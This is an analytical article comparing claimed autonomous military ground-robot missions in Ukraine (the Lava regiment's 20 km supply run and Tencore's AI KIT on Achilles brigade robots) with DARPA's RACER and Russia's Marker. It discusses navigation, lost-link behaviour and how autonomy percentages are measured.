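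The lidar version worked better with old maps, but the team had no figures because a flat battery corrupted the logs. With the November map, it failed beside snowbanks up to 3 metres high. The team then set the software to ignore every point less than 1.5 metres above the lidar, and it found its position from trees and other tall objects. Lava's robots are unlikely to encounter such deep snow, since even a metre would be exceptional around Kharkiv. But shelling also knocks down the trees and buildings that this fix uses as landmarks.

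A robot may also need help for some distance after passing an obstacle. In *Monocular Visual Teach and Repeat Aided by Local Ground Planarity* (2017), a parked vehicle on the path forced the researchers to drive their robot by hand for 59 metres before it found its position again. Lava's robot may likewise have been able to drive some of the 1.4 km that its operator drove, if the software had been able to locate it.

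These experiments also show why autonomy percentages from different tests are hard to compare. The 2017 paper's autonomy rate excludes the 59 metres. Boxan and colleagues reported 84.1% for the November map, although they listed only 218 metres of autonomous driving on a 577-metre route that the robot never finished. Lava's 93%, by contrast, is a share of the full 20 km.

Updating an old map requires another scan, which exposes a robot again. If the supply robots carry a lidar, each run can update the map for the next one. Xiao and colleagues' system does something similar. After each repeat, it checks for places where its position errors have grown, and if the changes are large enough, it retrains the network on data from those places. If only the special robot has a lidar, the regiment must decide how many supply runs to risk on an old map before sending that robot out again.

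### Recognising the road and choosing a movement

The robot has to use its cameras to detect what has changed since the scan. This is usually done with a neural network that labels each part of the picture as road, verge, obstacle or something else. Engineers train the network on many pictures that people have already labelled in this way. A network trained mostly on intact roads can fail on a track full of shell holes.

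The software then has to turn positions in the picture into distances. On flat ground, if a camera is at height h, a point at angle a below the horizon is h/tan a away. For a camera 1 metre above the ground, a stone 20 metres away is only 2.9 degrees below the horizon. If a bump tips the robot by half a degree and the software doesn't correct for it, the calculated distance becomes 17 or 24 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt. Gyroscopes can measure the tilt, and a second camera or a lidar can measure the distance more directly.

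Some obstacles are difficult for any of these sensors. A crater's near rim hides the bottom from a low camera until the robot is close. Deep mud can look like the rest of the road. Tall grass returns lidar echoes much as a solid object does, so software set to avoid anything that looks solid stops in front of it. If the software is set to drive through grass, the robot may hit a hidden stump. This problem could be why Lava's operator took over before the dense vegetation, or the plants may have hidden the features that the robot needed to find its position. InternetUA doesn't give the reason.

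Once the robot has located the road and obstacles, its software chooses a movement. Xiao and colleagues used a simple rule called pure pursuit, in which the robot aims for a point on the track a short distance ahead. If that point is L metres away and y metres to one side of the robot's heading, the robot drives along an arc with a radius of L²/(2y). For a point 3 metres away and half a metre to the side, the radius is 9 metres. The robot recalculates the arc as it moves, which brings it back to the track.

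Pure pursuit alone would drive the robot into a wreck lying on the track. To avoid the wreck, a planner can generate many short candidate paths, reject those that hit something, and choose the one that strays least from the track. According to the regiment, the AI makes this decision. The AI could be a neural network that produces the steering commands itself, or a conventional planner that uses a neural network only to recognise the road.

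Staying close to the scanned track helps in mined areas because another robot has already driven over that ground without setting anything off. But a robot that keeps using the same track is easier to ambush, and Russian drones can lay new mines there after the scan.

The operator faces a similar trade-off when setting the robot's speed. If a robot drives 15 km of a 20 km route at 12 km/h and the roughest 5 km at 5 km/h, the run takes two and a quarter hours, compared with four hours at 5 km/h throughout. But driving fast over craters could tip the robot over where nobody can safely fetch it.

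### What still needs a link

Kopach said in October that robots with AI depend less on a constant control link such as Starlink. UNITED24 Media wrote that they could keep operating during communication disruptions. The Ukrainian manufacturer Tencore says its own module can continue a task after losing the link completely, according to LB.ua's *Tencore готує до серійного виробництва модулі AI KIT для автономного керування НРК* (2026).

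The method makes Kopach's claim plausible only if the software and the map are on the robot. If the robot had to send its camera pictures to a distant server and wait for instructions, it would depend on the link as much as before. The regiment hasn't said where the software runs.

| Function | Can it run on the robot? | What it needs from a link |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the position on the map | yes | nothing |
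| Recognising the road and obstacles | yes | nothing |
| Steering and keeping to the set speeds | yes | nothing |
| Stopping when blocked or lost | yes | nothing, but the crew won't find out |
| Letting the crew know where it is | no | short messages |
| Receiving a new route or speed | no | short commands |
| Letting the operator watch through its cameras | no | continuous video |
| Letting the operator take over | no | continuous video and fast commands |

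The largest bandwidth saving comes from not having to stream video constantly. A 100-byte position report sent every second uses 800 bits per second, while a video stream might use 2 million, or 2,500 times as much. For most of the route, a crew could therefore use a radio link too weak for remote driving.

The operator still needs a good link wherever the software can't drive the robot. At 10 km/h, driving 1.4 km takes more than eight minutes, and if the link fails during that time, the robot is stuck. The crew can prepare for a patch of dense vegetation because it is visible in the scan, either by routing the robot around it or by putting a relay drone above it. Craters and wrecks that appeared after the scan are not in it, and they may be in places with no signal.

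The regiment also claims that operators who no longer have to steer can concentrate on mines and ambushes by FPV drones. This advantage depends even more on the link, because operators need continuous video to spot these threats through the robot's cameras. A reconnaissance drone overhead could provide the video instead, but the operator would still need a link to the robot to stop or reroute it. If that link fails, the robot may be able to drive on, but nobody can steer it away from an ambush ahead.

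Charter97's article, which relays the regiment's November video, makes the stronger claim that operators can control the robot remotely regardless of problems with communications or Starlink. This can't be literally true, because remote control needs some kind of link. The robot may have a backup link, or Charter97 may have garbled the regiment's claim. UNITED24 Media's account of the same video says that the robot depends less on Starlink.

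A robot without a link also can't receive new orders. If the infantry leave their position while the robot is on its way, it will continue to the old position and may deliver its load to Russian soldiers.

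## The Achilles brigade's 17-hour mission with Tencore's AI KIT

Another Ukrainian unit may have sent a self-driving robot into combat before the Lava regiment did. On 2 December 2026 Militarnyi reported that the 429th Achilles Unmanned Systems Brigade had tested such robots on a combat mission in late August. The robots were Termits with AI KIT, a hardware and software module that can take over the steering. Their manufacturer, Tencore, told Militarnyi that the route took 17 hours and called the mission the world's first military operation with AI-controlled ground platforms.

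Tencore's director, Maksym Vasylchenko, started work on the Termit ground robot in early 2024, when friends in the 17th Tank Brigade asked him for automated transport, according to ITC.ua's *Performing tasks on the front lines without putting people at risk*. The first ten robots went to combat units that March. Rozouvan (2026) reported in *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles* that the company had delivered more than 4,000 ground robots to the Ukrainian armed forces.

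### Seventeen hours, distance unknown

Militarnyi's December article gives the duration of the mission but not the distance, the share of the route that the software drove, or the number of robots. The text mentions "vehicles", so there were presumably at least two, but the caption of the only photograph from the mission describes one.

The distance is hard to infer from the mission's duration. A robot driving steadily at 5 km/h would cover 85 km in 17 hours. If the route was 20 km long, like Lava's, the average speed was only 1.2 km/h. Long stops could explain this. The robot might drive for four hours and spend thirteen under trees, waiting for drones to leave or for a signal to return. Militarnyi reports that AI KIT also works when the robot is stationary, and that the robot uses little power on standby. A mission spent mostly waiting is therefore technically plausible, but Tencore hasn't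 described one.

Ukraine has about 14 hours of daylight and 10 of night in late August, so if the 17-hour mission ran without a break, it included at least three hours of darkness and almost seven of daylight. That would make it a broader test than a drive in daylight alone if the software was steering in the dark, but an operator may have steered during those hours.

The cargo is unknown too. Militarnyi illustrated its article with an armed Termit but didn't mention a weapon on the August robots. Tencore's co-founder Roman Tkachenko told Rozouvan in July that "a very small number" of the company's robots served in combat roles, so a supply run seems more likely.

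### One mission or two

Tencore had already mentioned a summer mission three weeks earlier. In Militarnyi's *TENCORE’s Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs* (2026), published on 11 November, Vasylchenko called AI KIT's first combat mission "possibly the first of its kind in the world" but did not name the unit. Katola noted both points when reporting the firmer December claim.

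Two details in the November interview don't match the December account. Vasylchenko spoke of a single robot ("the robot") and of the commander of an unmanned systems regiment, while Achilles is a brigade. Neither mismatch is serious, as he could have been describing one of several robots and may have used the unit's old name from 2025, when it was a regiment.

The two statements probably describe the same mission. Both place it in the summer and present it as a first, and AI KIT can have had only one first combat mission. In December, Tencore described the 17-hour run as "the mission we announced in the news", which may refer to the November interview. If there were two missions, the one in late August may have been the second, in which case Tencore claimed its world first for the wrong mission.

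Vasylchenko said the company had kept the mission quiet so that the enemy wouldn't learn in advance about the capabilities it was developing. That is a reasonable explanation for withholding the route and the unit, but less so for the capabilities, because Tencore had advertised AI KIT in July, including what a robot does when it loses its signal.

The company has not explained why it dropped the word "possibly" either. On 29 November, three days before the December article, UNITED24 Media called Lava's drive the world's first reported mission of its kind. That may have prompted Tencore to speak up, but it isn't evidence of who was first.

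### What the robot does when it loses the link

Vasylchenko told Militarnyi that users rely on AI KIT mainly when they lose both the signal and the positioning data. The robot detects the loss and then follows rules programmed in advance, since nobody can predict where on a route the link will fail.

Tencore hasn't described how the module detects a lost link. Usually, the operator's station sends a short message several times a second, and the robot starts a timer when the messages stop. If the robot waits two seconds before reacting, it travels just under 3 metres at 5 km/h. A shorter wait would make it react to every brief signal dropout. A longer wait matters little if the software is already steering, but if a person was driving, the robot needs to stop or take over quickly.

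The published rule for what the robot does next has changed. At the July launch, the robot was to turn 180 degrees and retrace its route, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Українська Tencore випустила АІ-модуль для наземних роботизованих комплексів* (2026). InternetUA's *Українська Tencore створила екосистему наземних дронів і представила модуль автономного керування* (2026) reported that by October it could either continue along the route or return to base. In November, Vasylchenko mentioned only continuing the mission.

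Turning back is easier. The robot had a signal a short while ago, so it has a good chance of finding one again behind it, unless the Russians have switched on a jammer that covers the whole area. It has also just crossed that ground without getting stuck. A Termit is 1.44 metres long and 1.24 metres wide, and a tracked vehicle can turn on the spot by running its tracks in opposite directions, so it needs a clear circle only about 1.9 metres across.

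The robot must have recorded its outward path to retrace it, but Tencore has not disclosed how. If it stored satellite positions, jamming could stop it from using them on the way back. If it recorded its surroundings, the return would be a form of teach and repeat, with the outward drive as the teaching run.

Suppose a robot on a 10 km supply run loses its link after 6 km. It could continue for only 4 km more, but over ground it has not yet crossed, or drive 6 km back and leave the infantry without supplies. The crew decides before the robot leaves which it will do, and might choose to have it return when the load is routine and continue when the soldiers have run out of water.

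A robot that arrives without a communications link also has to be unloaded. Termits can already carry equipment that drops the cargo automatically at the end of the route, but Tencore told Militarnyi that no customer has yet asked for the robot to do this on its own when communications are down.

### Looking for tracks instead of following a map

Lava's robot compares its surroundings with a 3D map of the route. According to Tencore, AI KIT instead works from what it can detect at that moment. Off-road, it looks for a path or other vehicles' tracks and assesses whether the robot can drive there. A fixed algorithm then determines whether the robot continues and what it does if the way is blocked. At least some of the decisions therefore come from conventional programming, although Tencore calls the robots AI-controlled.

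The module needs to determine an obstacle's size and whether the robot can push through it, but not whether it is a fallen tree or a wrecked car. Size determines whether there is room to pass. If a Termit needs 20 cm of clearance on each side, it needs a gap of 1.64 metres, so a wreck that covers half of a 3-metre track blocks it unless the verge is drivable. A robot can push through a clump of grass but not through a concrete block of the same size.

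At night and in bad weather, AI KIT uses a thermal camera, which forms an image from the heat objects give off. The camera works without light but relies on differences in temperature. Around dawn and dusk, the ground and the objects on it can briefly reach the same temperature and become hard to tell apart. An unbroken 17-hour mission in late August would have included at least one of these periods.

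| Step | Lava's scanned route | AI KIT as Tencore describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | another robot drives the route and scans it | no scan mentioned |
| Finding the robot's position | by matching its surroundings to the map | not explained |
| Choosing where to drive | along the scanned track, checking the road with cameras | along a path or vehicle tracks that it finds |
| Meeting an obstacle | AI decides how to move; the operator can step in | judges size and nature, then applies a preset rule |
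| Driving in the dark | not explained | thermal camera |
| Losing the link | said to depend less on it; no rule published | continues or turns back by preset rules |

Tencore's approach avoids sending a scanning robot into the kill zone, and a unit could use it on a route that no robot has driven. It should also cope better with fresh damage because it doesn't rely on a map that can go out of date. Lava's crew, however, can study the scan beforehand and plan for difficult places, such as dense vegetation.

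The main gap in Tencore's account is how the robot determines its position. Following tracks can keep it on drivable ground, but where they fork, one branch may lead to the infantry and the other to an abandoned gun position or to the Russians. To choose correctly, the robot has to know roughly where it is. Satellite positioning would be enough if it worked. Without it, the robot would have to rely on dead reckoning, which could drift far enough over 10 km for the robot to confuse two nearby turnings.

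Truck ruts can also be a poor guide for a small robot. A truck's wheels are roughly 2 metres apart, so a Termit can't fit both of its tracks in the ruts. It has to drive on the ridge between them or tilt with one side in a rut, and mud that a truck got through may stop it.

### "Complete" loss of communications

The November and December accounts of what AI KIT can do are hard to reconcile. In November, Militarnyi wrote that the technology lets robots carry out combat missions with communications and navigation completely denied. In December, Tencore told Militarnyi that it was still working on getting robots to keep moving without operator input, communications or GPS. It said this capability was missing for most of the missions requested of it.

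Both statements could be true if they describe different capabilities. A robot that loses its link and then turns back, or drives on for a few hundred metres, is operating without communications, but completing a long mission with no operator, link or satellite positioning at any point is much harder. The statements may also refer to different versions, since the November article distinguishes the version units had tested from the larger batch being prepared.

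Even so, the December statement deserves more weight because Tencore was acting against its commercial interest when it volunteered that its module for jammed areas can't yet do most of what customers ask for. Lava's Andrii Kopach, who also had reason to sound optimistic, gave a similar assessment of his regiment's system, which uses different technology and can handle on average only 20–30% of typical routes by itself.

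The August mission therefore probably relied on an operator, a data link or satellite positioning for at least part of the way, and Tencore hasn't claimed otherwise.

### The "more than 30%" figure

The title of Militarnyi's November article credits AI KIT with saving over 30% of ground robots and attributes the figure to "Combat Unit Statistics". Militarnyi got the figure through Vasylchenko, who said that the regiment's commander sent Tencore an audio message after the mission and that, by the commander's statistics, the module had helped to "save more than 30% of the assets". Militarnyi did not name the commander, who was probably from Achilles if the two statements concern the same mission.

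It isn't clear what the percentage measures. Kopach's estimate that ground robots on active parts of the front usually last three or four missions provides a rough baseline. If the risk is the same on every mission, that lifespan means 25 to 33 robots lost per 100 missions. There are at least three ways to read the claim:

- **Losses fell by 30%.** The unit would now lose about 18 to 23 robots per 100 missions, and the average robot would last about four to six missions. This is a useful gain and easy to believe.
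- **The loss rate fell by 30 percentage points.** Almost no robots would be lost any more. This is very unlikely, because a module that handles lost signals can't stop an FPV drone.
- **30% of the robots came back by themselves after losing the link.** This would be a count of rescues, but crews might have recovered some of these robots anyway, for example when the signal returned.

Even the first reading requires more data than the commander is likely to have had. Suppose a unit loses three of ten robots without AI KIT and two of ten with it. Losses are a third lower, but the difference is one robot. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the loss rate from 30% to 21% with the usual statistical test, a unit would need about 360 missions with the module and 360 without. By 11 November, Tencore had delivered little more than 20 modules across all units. If each was lost with its robot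 after about five missions, the modules would have completed around 100 missions.

How crews assign the modules can also distort the result. A crew may put its scarce modules on its best robots or keep them for routes it knows well, which would make AI KIT look better than it is. Saving them for the most heavily jammed routes would have the opposite effect.

For a convincing comparison, the unit would install AI KIT on every robot and switch its lost-link functions on or off at random before each mission. It would then count how many robots set out, lost their link, came back and delivered their load. Deliveries need a separate count because a robot can turn back safely without delivering its cargo. A commander might well refuse to switch off functions that could save a robot. In that case the unit could compare missions on the same route, in the same week and with similar loads, though the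 result would be less certain.

Until someone publishes such numbers, the 30% is best treated as a satisfied user's impression. It still has some value, because the commander could see robots return that he would otherwise have counted as lost. Militarnyi also reported that the next modules were going to units that had already used AI KIT or had recommended it to others.

### Production

In November Vasylchenko said 210 more modules were scheduled for delivery, about ten times the number already with combat units. Militarnyi's December article gave no newer figure. The delivered and scheduled modules together would equip about 6% of the 4,000 robots Tencore had delivered by July, and a smaller share if robots built since then are included.

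Компьютерное Обозрение reported that Tencore had offered the first ten modules free, so the early numbers are weak evidence of demand. An order for 210 would be better evidence that units find AI KIT useful, but Vasylchenko did not say who was paying for them or when they would arrive.

### Which mission was first

| | Achilles brigade and Tencore | Lava regiment |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the mission | late August 2026 | not published |
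| Date of the first public claim | 11 November; unit named on 2 December | 28 October |
| Length | 17 hours, distance not given | 20 km, duration not given |
| Share driven by the software | not given | 93% |
| Operator's part | not given | drove 1.4 km |
| Who makes the claim | the manufacturer | the regiment |
| Proof offered | a Facebook video and a photograph | a video |

Achilles probably carried out its mission before Lava did. Lava's drive could have come first only if the regiment waited at least two months to announce it. Units do sometimes hold back news for that long, but nothing in the reports suggests that Lava did. The late-August date for the Achilles mission comes from Tencore, and Militarnyi quoted nobody from the brigade. Dated logs from both robots would show which mission came first.

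Lava announced its mission two weeks before the Achilles mission became public. On the day of Lava's announcement, Objectiv wrote that the regiment had carried out such a mission for the first time in history, and the next morning 24 Канал called it the first of its kind in combat conditions. Tencore was keeping the Achilles mission secret at the time, so neither outlet could have known about it.

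If a world first requires a stated degree of autonomy, only Lava's mission qualifies. Its 93% figure is unverified, but readers can compare it with other results. Tencore's claim to a world first doesn't specify how much of the August route its software drove, which may have been nearly all of it or only a small part. Neither video can show whether a person or the software was steering.

Lava's operator drove its robot for 1.4 km, and Tencore has not claimed that its robots ran without an operator, so neither mission was the first without human intervention.

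Lava's claim concerned an autonomous logistics mission in combat conditions. The Achilles mission undercuts that claim if its robots were carrying supplies and the software did most of the steering. If the robots were doing something else, both units could be right. Tencore's claim covers any military operation with AI-controlled ground platforms, so one earlier case anywhere, whatever the task, would disprove it. Vehicles in other countries had driven themselves long distances years earlier, but not in combat.

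Neither side can rule out an earlier mission that nobody has announced. Tencore did not announce its own mission for more than ten weeks, and a Russian unit or another Ukrainian one could also have kept a mission secret.

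## Long autonomous drives outside combat

Two decades before the Lava regiment's supply run, driverless vehicles had covered more than ten times its distance. *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (2018) recounts that in 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, set teams a desert course of about 240 km. No vehicle got further than 12 km. A year later, five vehicles finished a 212 km course, and the winner, Stanford University's Stanley, took just under seven hours. The rules barred people from steering, so the vehicles drove without human intervention.

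In 2005, DARPA gave each team a list of satellite coordinates that traced the route, which ran mostly along dirt roads, and nobody jammed the satellite signals. Later programmes tried to do without some of these advantages.

### DARPA's RACER programme

DARPA started RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency) in 2021 to develop vehicles that can drive themselves fast off-road. Earlier military systems had averaged at most 2.5 metres per second, or 9 km/h, in complex terrain, according to DARPA's *Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency* (2020), a call for research proposals. Off-road driving is difficult because the soil may give way, a bush may hide a rock, and there are none of the lanes, good maps and limited range of obstacles found on roads.

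A faster vehicle has to detect obstacles from further away. Suppose the software takes half a second to assess the ground, and the vehicle then brakes at 3 metres per second squared. At 10 km/h, it travels 1.4 metres before braking and 1.3 metres while braking, or less than 3 metres in all. At 54 km/h, it travels 7.5 metres before braking and 37.5 metres while braking, or 45 metres in all. Lidar returns few points from ground that far away.

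The half-second delay is realistic, since *RoadRunner M&M* (2024) reports the same delay for the RACER software of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). It describes the software as unreliable at long range and high speed, where lidar data are sparse. The software could drive at up to 54 km/h, according to *RoadRunner* (2024). It had to reach a set of goal positions without GPS or a precise map. It built a map as it drove by labelling trail, vegetation, rock and other features in images from four colour cameras and combining the labels with lidar distances. Lava's robot, by contrast, started with a 3D map of its whole route.

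DARPA gave JPL, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Washington identical two-ton vehicles, sensors and computers so that it could compare their software. In the first experiment, in spring 2022, the teams completed more than 40 runs of about 3 km each and reached top speeds of just under 32 km/h, according to DARPA (2022).

The third experiment, in the Mojave Desert in March 2023, included the first runs with nobody on board, though a safety operator followed in another vehicle. DARPA's *RACER's off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023) reports more than 55 runs of roughly 6 to 18 km, totaling 396 km in 24.6 hours. The average speed was therefore 16 km/h, nearly twice the old limit. RACER's manager, Stuart Young, wanted the vehicles to be at least as fast as an M1 Abrams tank, whose speed he estimated at 28 km/h in an interview with AFCEA, an American association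 for military communications.

The fourth experiment, in Texas in late 2023, was a better test of driving on unfamiliar ground because the teams had never driven there, had no sensor data from the area and got no practice runs. The courses crossed ditches and creeks among trees and rocks. According to DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024), the vehicles completed over 30 runs of 5 to 16 km, more than 240 km in total, at up to 48 km/h. They did as well at night as by day. A 12-ton tracked vehicle also drove more than 48 km, but in a simpler mode, following a set route.

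The large totals are sums of dozens of runs. The longest single run in either experiment was about 18 km, slightly less than the 18.6 km that Lava's software drove on one route.

DARPA did not publish how often people intervened. "Driverless" and "unoccupied" only mean that nobody sat in the vehicle. People must have intervened sometimes, because Young said after the third experiment that the teams had reduced interventions, and DARPA set a goal of fewer in the next phase.

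### RACER's final trials and its successors

RACER's eighth and last experiment took place at Fort Irwin, California, and the programme was ending when DARPA published *RACER's finish line* (2026) in January. By then soldiers were using the vehicles themselves. In October 2025 Army engineers demonstrated mine clearing with the 12-ton vehicle at Fort Hood, Texas. In November the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, playing the enemy in a large exercise, sent the smaller vehicles on long-range reconnaissance. Young said such robots could replace scouts who go 12 or 15 km into enemy territory.

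DARPA says the vehicles crossed complex terrain "without human intervention" in these final tests but gives no distances. UNITED24 Media used the same phrase for Lava's mission, even though an operator probably drove 1.4 km of it. DARPA also recommends the technology to private equity firms in its article, so its praise is partly a sales pitch.

Field AI, from JPL, and Overland AI, from the University of Washington, both grew out of RACER. In June 2026 the US Marine Corps moved to buy autonomous ground vehicles under a $20 million production contract (Seck, 2026, *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles*). In October Overland AI presented the IBEX, a vehicle the Marines had selected, which carries about 900 kg and is meant to support defences against drones (Schlosser, 2026, *Overland AI unveils IBEX, a new autonomous ground vehicle*).

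Four RACER vehicles also took part in a simulated attack at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on 15 October 2026. One climbed a hill with the help of satellite images while the other three waited, according to Campbell and Slayton (2026) in *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets*. A vehicle driving without a precise map can therefore still have some information about the ground.

The US has moved more slowly on supply robots. In December 2026 the US Army was still preparing to test robots that haul supplies in Arctic conditions, according to *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic* (Peck, 2026). Ukraine had averaged more than 1,000 ground robot missions a day in October, most of them supply runs, though people usually steered the robots.

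### Russia's Marker robot

Marker is an experimental robot that the Russian company Android Technics built for the Advanced Research Foundation, Russia's counterpart to DARPA. Army Recognition reported an announcement by the foundation's press department that Marker had driven 30 km by itself through snow-covered forest and steppe. The Sputniks Orbit (2021), a blog that carried the announcement in January 2021, adds that the test took place in the Chelyabinsk region of the Urals and lasted an hour and a half. That would make the average speed 20 km/h, faster than the RACER average in the Mojave. However, the blog is a weak source for the duration, and the developer chose the terrain.

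Army Recognition reports that Marker was given a plan of the route beforehand, but the blog says it was given the coordinates of a destination and found its own way around trees and ravines, which is much harder. Both accounts mention neural networks, and the blog adds that the robot relied on a vision system. Neither explains how Marker determined its position. It may have used satellite positioning, which would work in the Urals but might not at the front.

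The foundation planned further drives of 50, 100 and 200 km. It later said that Marker had covered 100 km "in fully autonomous mode" in summer 2021, according to Shephard Media's *Russian UGVs make headway of sorts*. The claim has the same weakness as Lava's, because the organisation behind the robot reported a success without saying how many attempts had failed. "Fully autonomous" suggests that nobody took over, but the reports include no log or count of interventions.

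DARPA's figures are also self-reported, but they deserve more confidence because they cover many runs by several competing teams, and because Army and Marine Corps representatives attended the third experiment.

Marker's later work was slower and more practical. Android Technics told the state news agency TASS that the robot had patrolled the perimeter of Russia's Vostochny spaceport by itself in a ten-day trial, Army Recognition reported. Android Technics head Yevgeny Dudorov later said, "We have completed the work on the Marker", according to Popular Science's *Russia’s Marker robot is a testbed for its next-gen military tech*.

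The 100 km drive doesn't seem to have changed how Russia's front-line robots worked. More than four years later, Russian soldiers reportedly had to walk with their robots after losing Starlink. This fits the usual gap in capability between a well-equipped prototype and cheap machines built by the thousands.

| | RACER, Mojave, 2023 | RACER, Texas, 2023 | Marker, 2021 | Lava, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
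| Terrain | desert with rocks and ditches | trees, ditches and creeks | snowy forest and steppe (30 km drive) | supply route in the Kharkiv sector |
| Distance | 55+ runs of 6–18 km | 30+ runs of 5–16 km | 30 km, then 100 km | 20 km |
| Speed | average 16 km/h, top 40 | top 48 km/h | average 20 km/h over 30 km | not given |
| Known beforehand | no precise map (JPL's software) | area new to the teams | a route plan or a destination | 3D map of the route |
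| Driven by a person | not given | not given | not given; 100 km drive called "fully autonomous" | 1.4 km |
| Who reported it | DARPA | DARPA | the developer | the regiment |

### How to score an autonomous drive

Lava's 93% is the share of the distance that the software drove. Another measure is the average distance the software drives per takeover, (D − m)/n, where D is the length of the route, m is the distance a person drives and n is the number of takeovers. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) uses similar measures, for both distance and time, to assess robots that survey forests. If Lava's operator took over once for 1.4 km, the average is 18.6 km. If the operator took over fourteen times for 100 metres each, the software's share is still 93%, but the average falls to about 1.3 km.

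Short takeovers also take more time than their distance suggests, because the operator first has to work out what has gone wrong. Suppose the operator drives at 5 km/h and each takeover begins with one minute of studying the camera picture while the robot stands still. Fourteen takeovers then occupy the operator for 31 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for a single takeover covering the same total distance.

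The average autonomous distance per takeover, L, also gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next run will need no help. In the forest study, interventions followed a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If takeovers at the front followed the same distribution, the chance of driving d kilometres without one would be e^(−d/L).

| The same 20 km run | One takeover of 1.4 km | Fourteen takeovers of 100 m |
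|---|---|---|
| Software's share of the distance | 93% | 93% |
| Autonomous distance per takeover | 18.6 km | about 1.3 km |
| Operator's time | 18 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Chance of a 5 km run without help | 76% | 2% |
| Runs completed without help | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

The 76% is very uncertain. With one takeover in 18.6 km, the true average distance between takeovers could be anywhere from about 3 km to more than 700 km, using the usual 95% range for a single random event. Takeovers at the front are also unlikely to be random, since they probably cluster in dense vegetation and around craters. Lava would have to publish results from many runs before anyone could estimate the average well.

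The share of missions completed without help is the harshest measure, because one short takeover makes the whole run a failure. Lava's run scores zero on it, even though the robot drove 18.6 km by itself. This is the right measure for a unit that expects to lose its data link. The 1.4 km of remote driving takes some of the operator's time while the link works, but the supplies don't arrive if the link fails before that stretch.

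InternetUA reported that battalion commander Andrii Kopach gave an average of 20–30% of typical routes. This figure could refer to distance or to missions, so it is hard to compare with the 93%.

Researchers also disagree about what to count:

- In *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026), the operator steps in if the vehicle is about to enter dangerous terrain or has committed to a dead end. The researchers include the time this takes in the result.
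- In *TravSUITE* (2026), the operator drives the vehicle past the obstacle and then hands back control. The researchers count takeovers caused by collisions separately, and measure speed only while the software is driving.
- In *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026), a safety driver sits in the vehicle and can't correct the software slightly. The only option is to take over completely.

The difference matters for Lava because its operator could correct the robot's track and set its speed on individual sections. If the regiment didn't count these corrections as driving, the 18.6 km may include places where the robot would have gone wrong without them. The reports don't include the number of corrections the operator made.

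RACER's published figures give detailed distances but not the number of interventions. The Mojave vehicles would have averaged about 7 km per intervention if there had been one per run, and about 40 km if there had been ten in total. The published figures therefore don't show whether RACER's software needed less help than Lava's.

### Self-driving vehicles on military operations before 2026

The drives described so far were tests or exercises, so none disproves a claim to be the first in combat. But armies had also used ground robots with some self-driving ability on operations.

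Israel's army used an uncrewed vehicle called the Guardium to patrol the border with Gaza more than a decade before Lava's mission. The Guardium could follow a programmed route by itself or be driven remotely. If the software did the driving, the patrols cast doubt on the robot manufacturer Tencore's claim that Lava's mission was the first military operation with AI-controlled ground platforms. Tencore could reply that following a programmed route is not AI, but its claim would then depend on how AI is defined.

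Supply robots also have a precedent in a war zone. In 2011 the US Army chose Lockheed Martin's Squad Mission Support System, a six-wheeled load carrier, for a trial with soldiers in Afghanistan. The vehicle could follow a soldier or drive itself to a set point, though following a person on foot is much easier than driving nearly 20 km with nobody ahead.

Russia sent four Markers to Ukraine in February 2023, according to Army Technology. The robot had driven long distances by itself in trials, but Army Technology's account of the deployment doesn't describe it driving itself in combat.

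These cases make a broad "world's first" claim hard to support. 24 Канал more narrowly called Lava's run the first combat logistics mission in which AI controlled a ground robot. Even that may be too broad, given the Afghan trial and the earlier Achilles mission. It is safer to call it the first publicly reported front-line supply run of this length with a stated share of autonomous driving, since secret or forgotten missions could disprove a stronger claim.

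### What is new about driving at the front

The driving itself was not new. Stanley had driven much further in 2005, and RACER's vehicles had driven at up to 48 km/h over ground their teams had never seen. Lava's robot had an easier navigation task because another robot had already scanned the route.

Lava's robot faced enemy drones, which RACER's vehicles did not, but it isn't clear that its software responded to them. Young told AFCEA that detecting and avoiding enemy forces was a "next-level skill" that would typically need different sensors and algorithms from those that avoid rocks. In Mukhina's account, the crew still had to watch for mines and Russian drones.

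Jamming is only partly a new problem for long autonomous drives. DARPA designed RACER to work without GPS, but in the Mojave a safety operator followed close behind the vehicle. Lava's operator depended on a data link that the Russians could try to jam.

Damaged roads are difficult for the same reasons as RACER's ditches and creek beds, and at the front they can also change between runs. Software that builds its map while driving doesn't depend on an old scan, but it may need new training for unfamiliar ground. Young said that RACER had cut the time for this training from weeks to a day, which is still slow if a road was shelled that morning.

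The biggest difference may be that nobody can safely fetch a stuck robot at the front. In a test, a failure causes a delay and perhaps requires a repair. An intervention rate that would be excellent in the Mojave could therefore be too high at the front. If Lava's robot needed help once every 18.6 km, and the link was down on one in four of those occasions, the regiment would lose a robot about every 74 km, or on roughly every fourth 20 km run, even without drone strikes.

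Lava's 18.6 km drive would be a real advance in affordable autonomy if its supply robot was simple and cheap. RACER used two-ton vehicles with lidar and four specialised cameras, while Ukrainian units need robots cheap enough to lose after a few missions. The regiment hasn't published the robot's model or price.

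## Armed ground robots and who decides to fire

Nobody has reported a weapon on the robot that made the Lava regiment's supply run in October 2026. But Ukraine also uses armed ground robots to attack Russian positions, and Lava has done so too. Headlines about these attacks tend not to distinguish between the absence of soldiers, software that steers the robot, and software that chooses targets.

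Keeping soldiers away from the fighting, automating the steering and automating the choice of targets can each occur without the others. If an operator in a shelter drives a robot armed with a machine gun and presses the trigger, no soldier is present, but a person does all the steering and aiming. On Lava's supply run, software did most of the steering, and the robot was unarmed. A wall-mounted gun that fires at anything moving selects its own targets but stays in one place.

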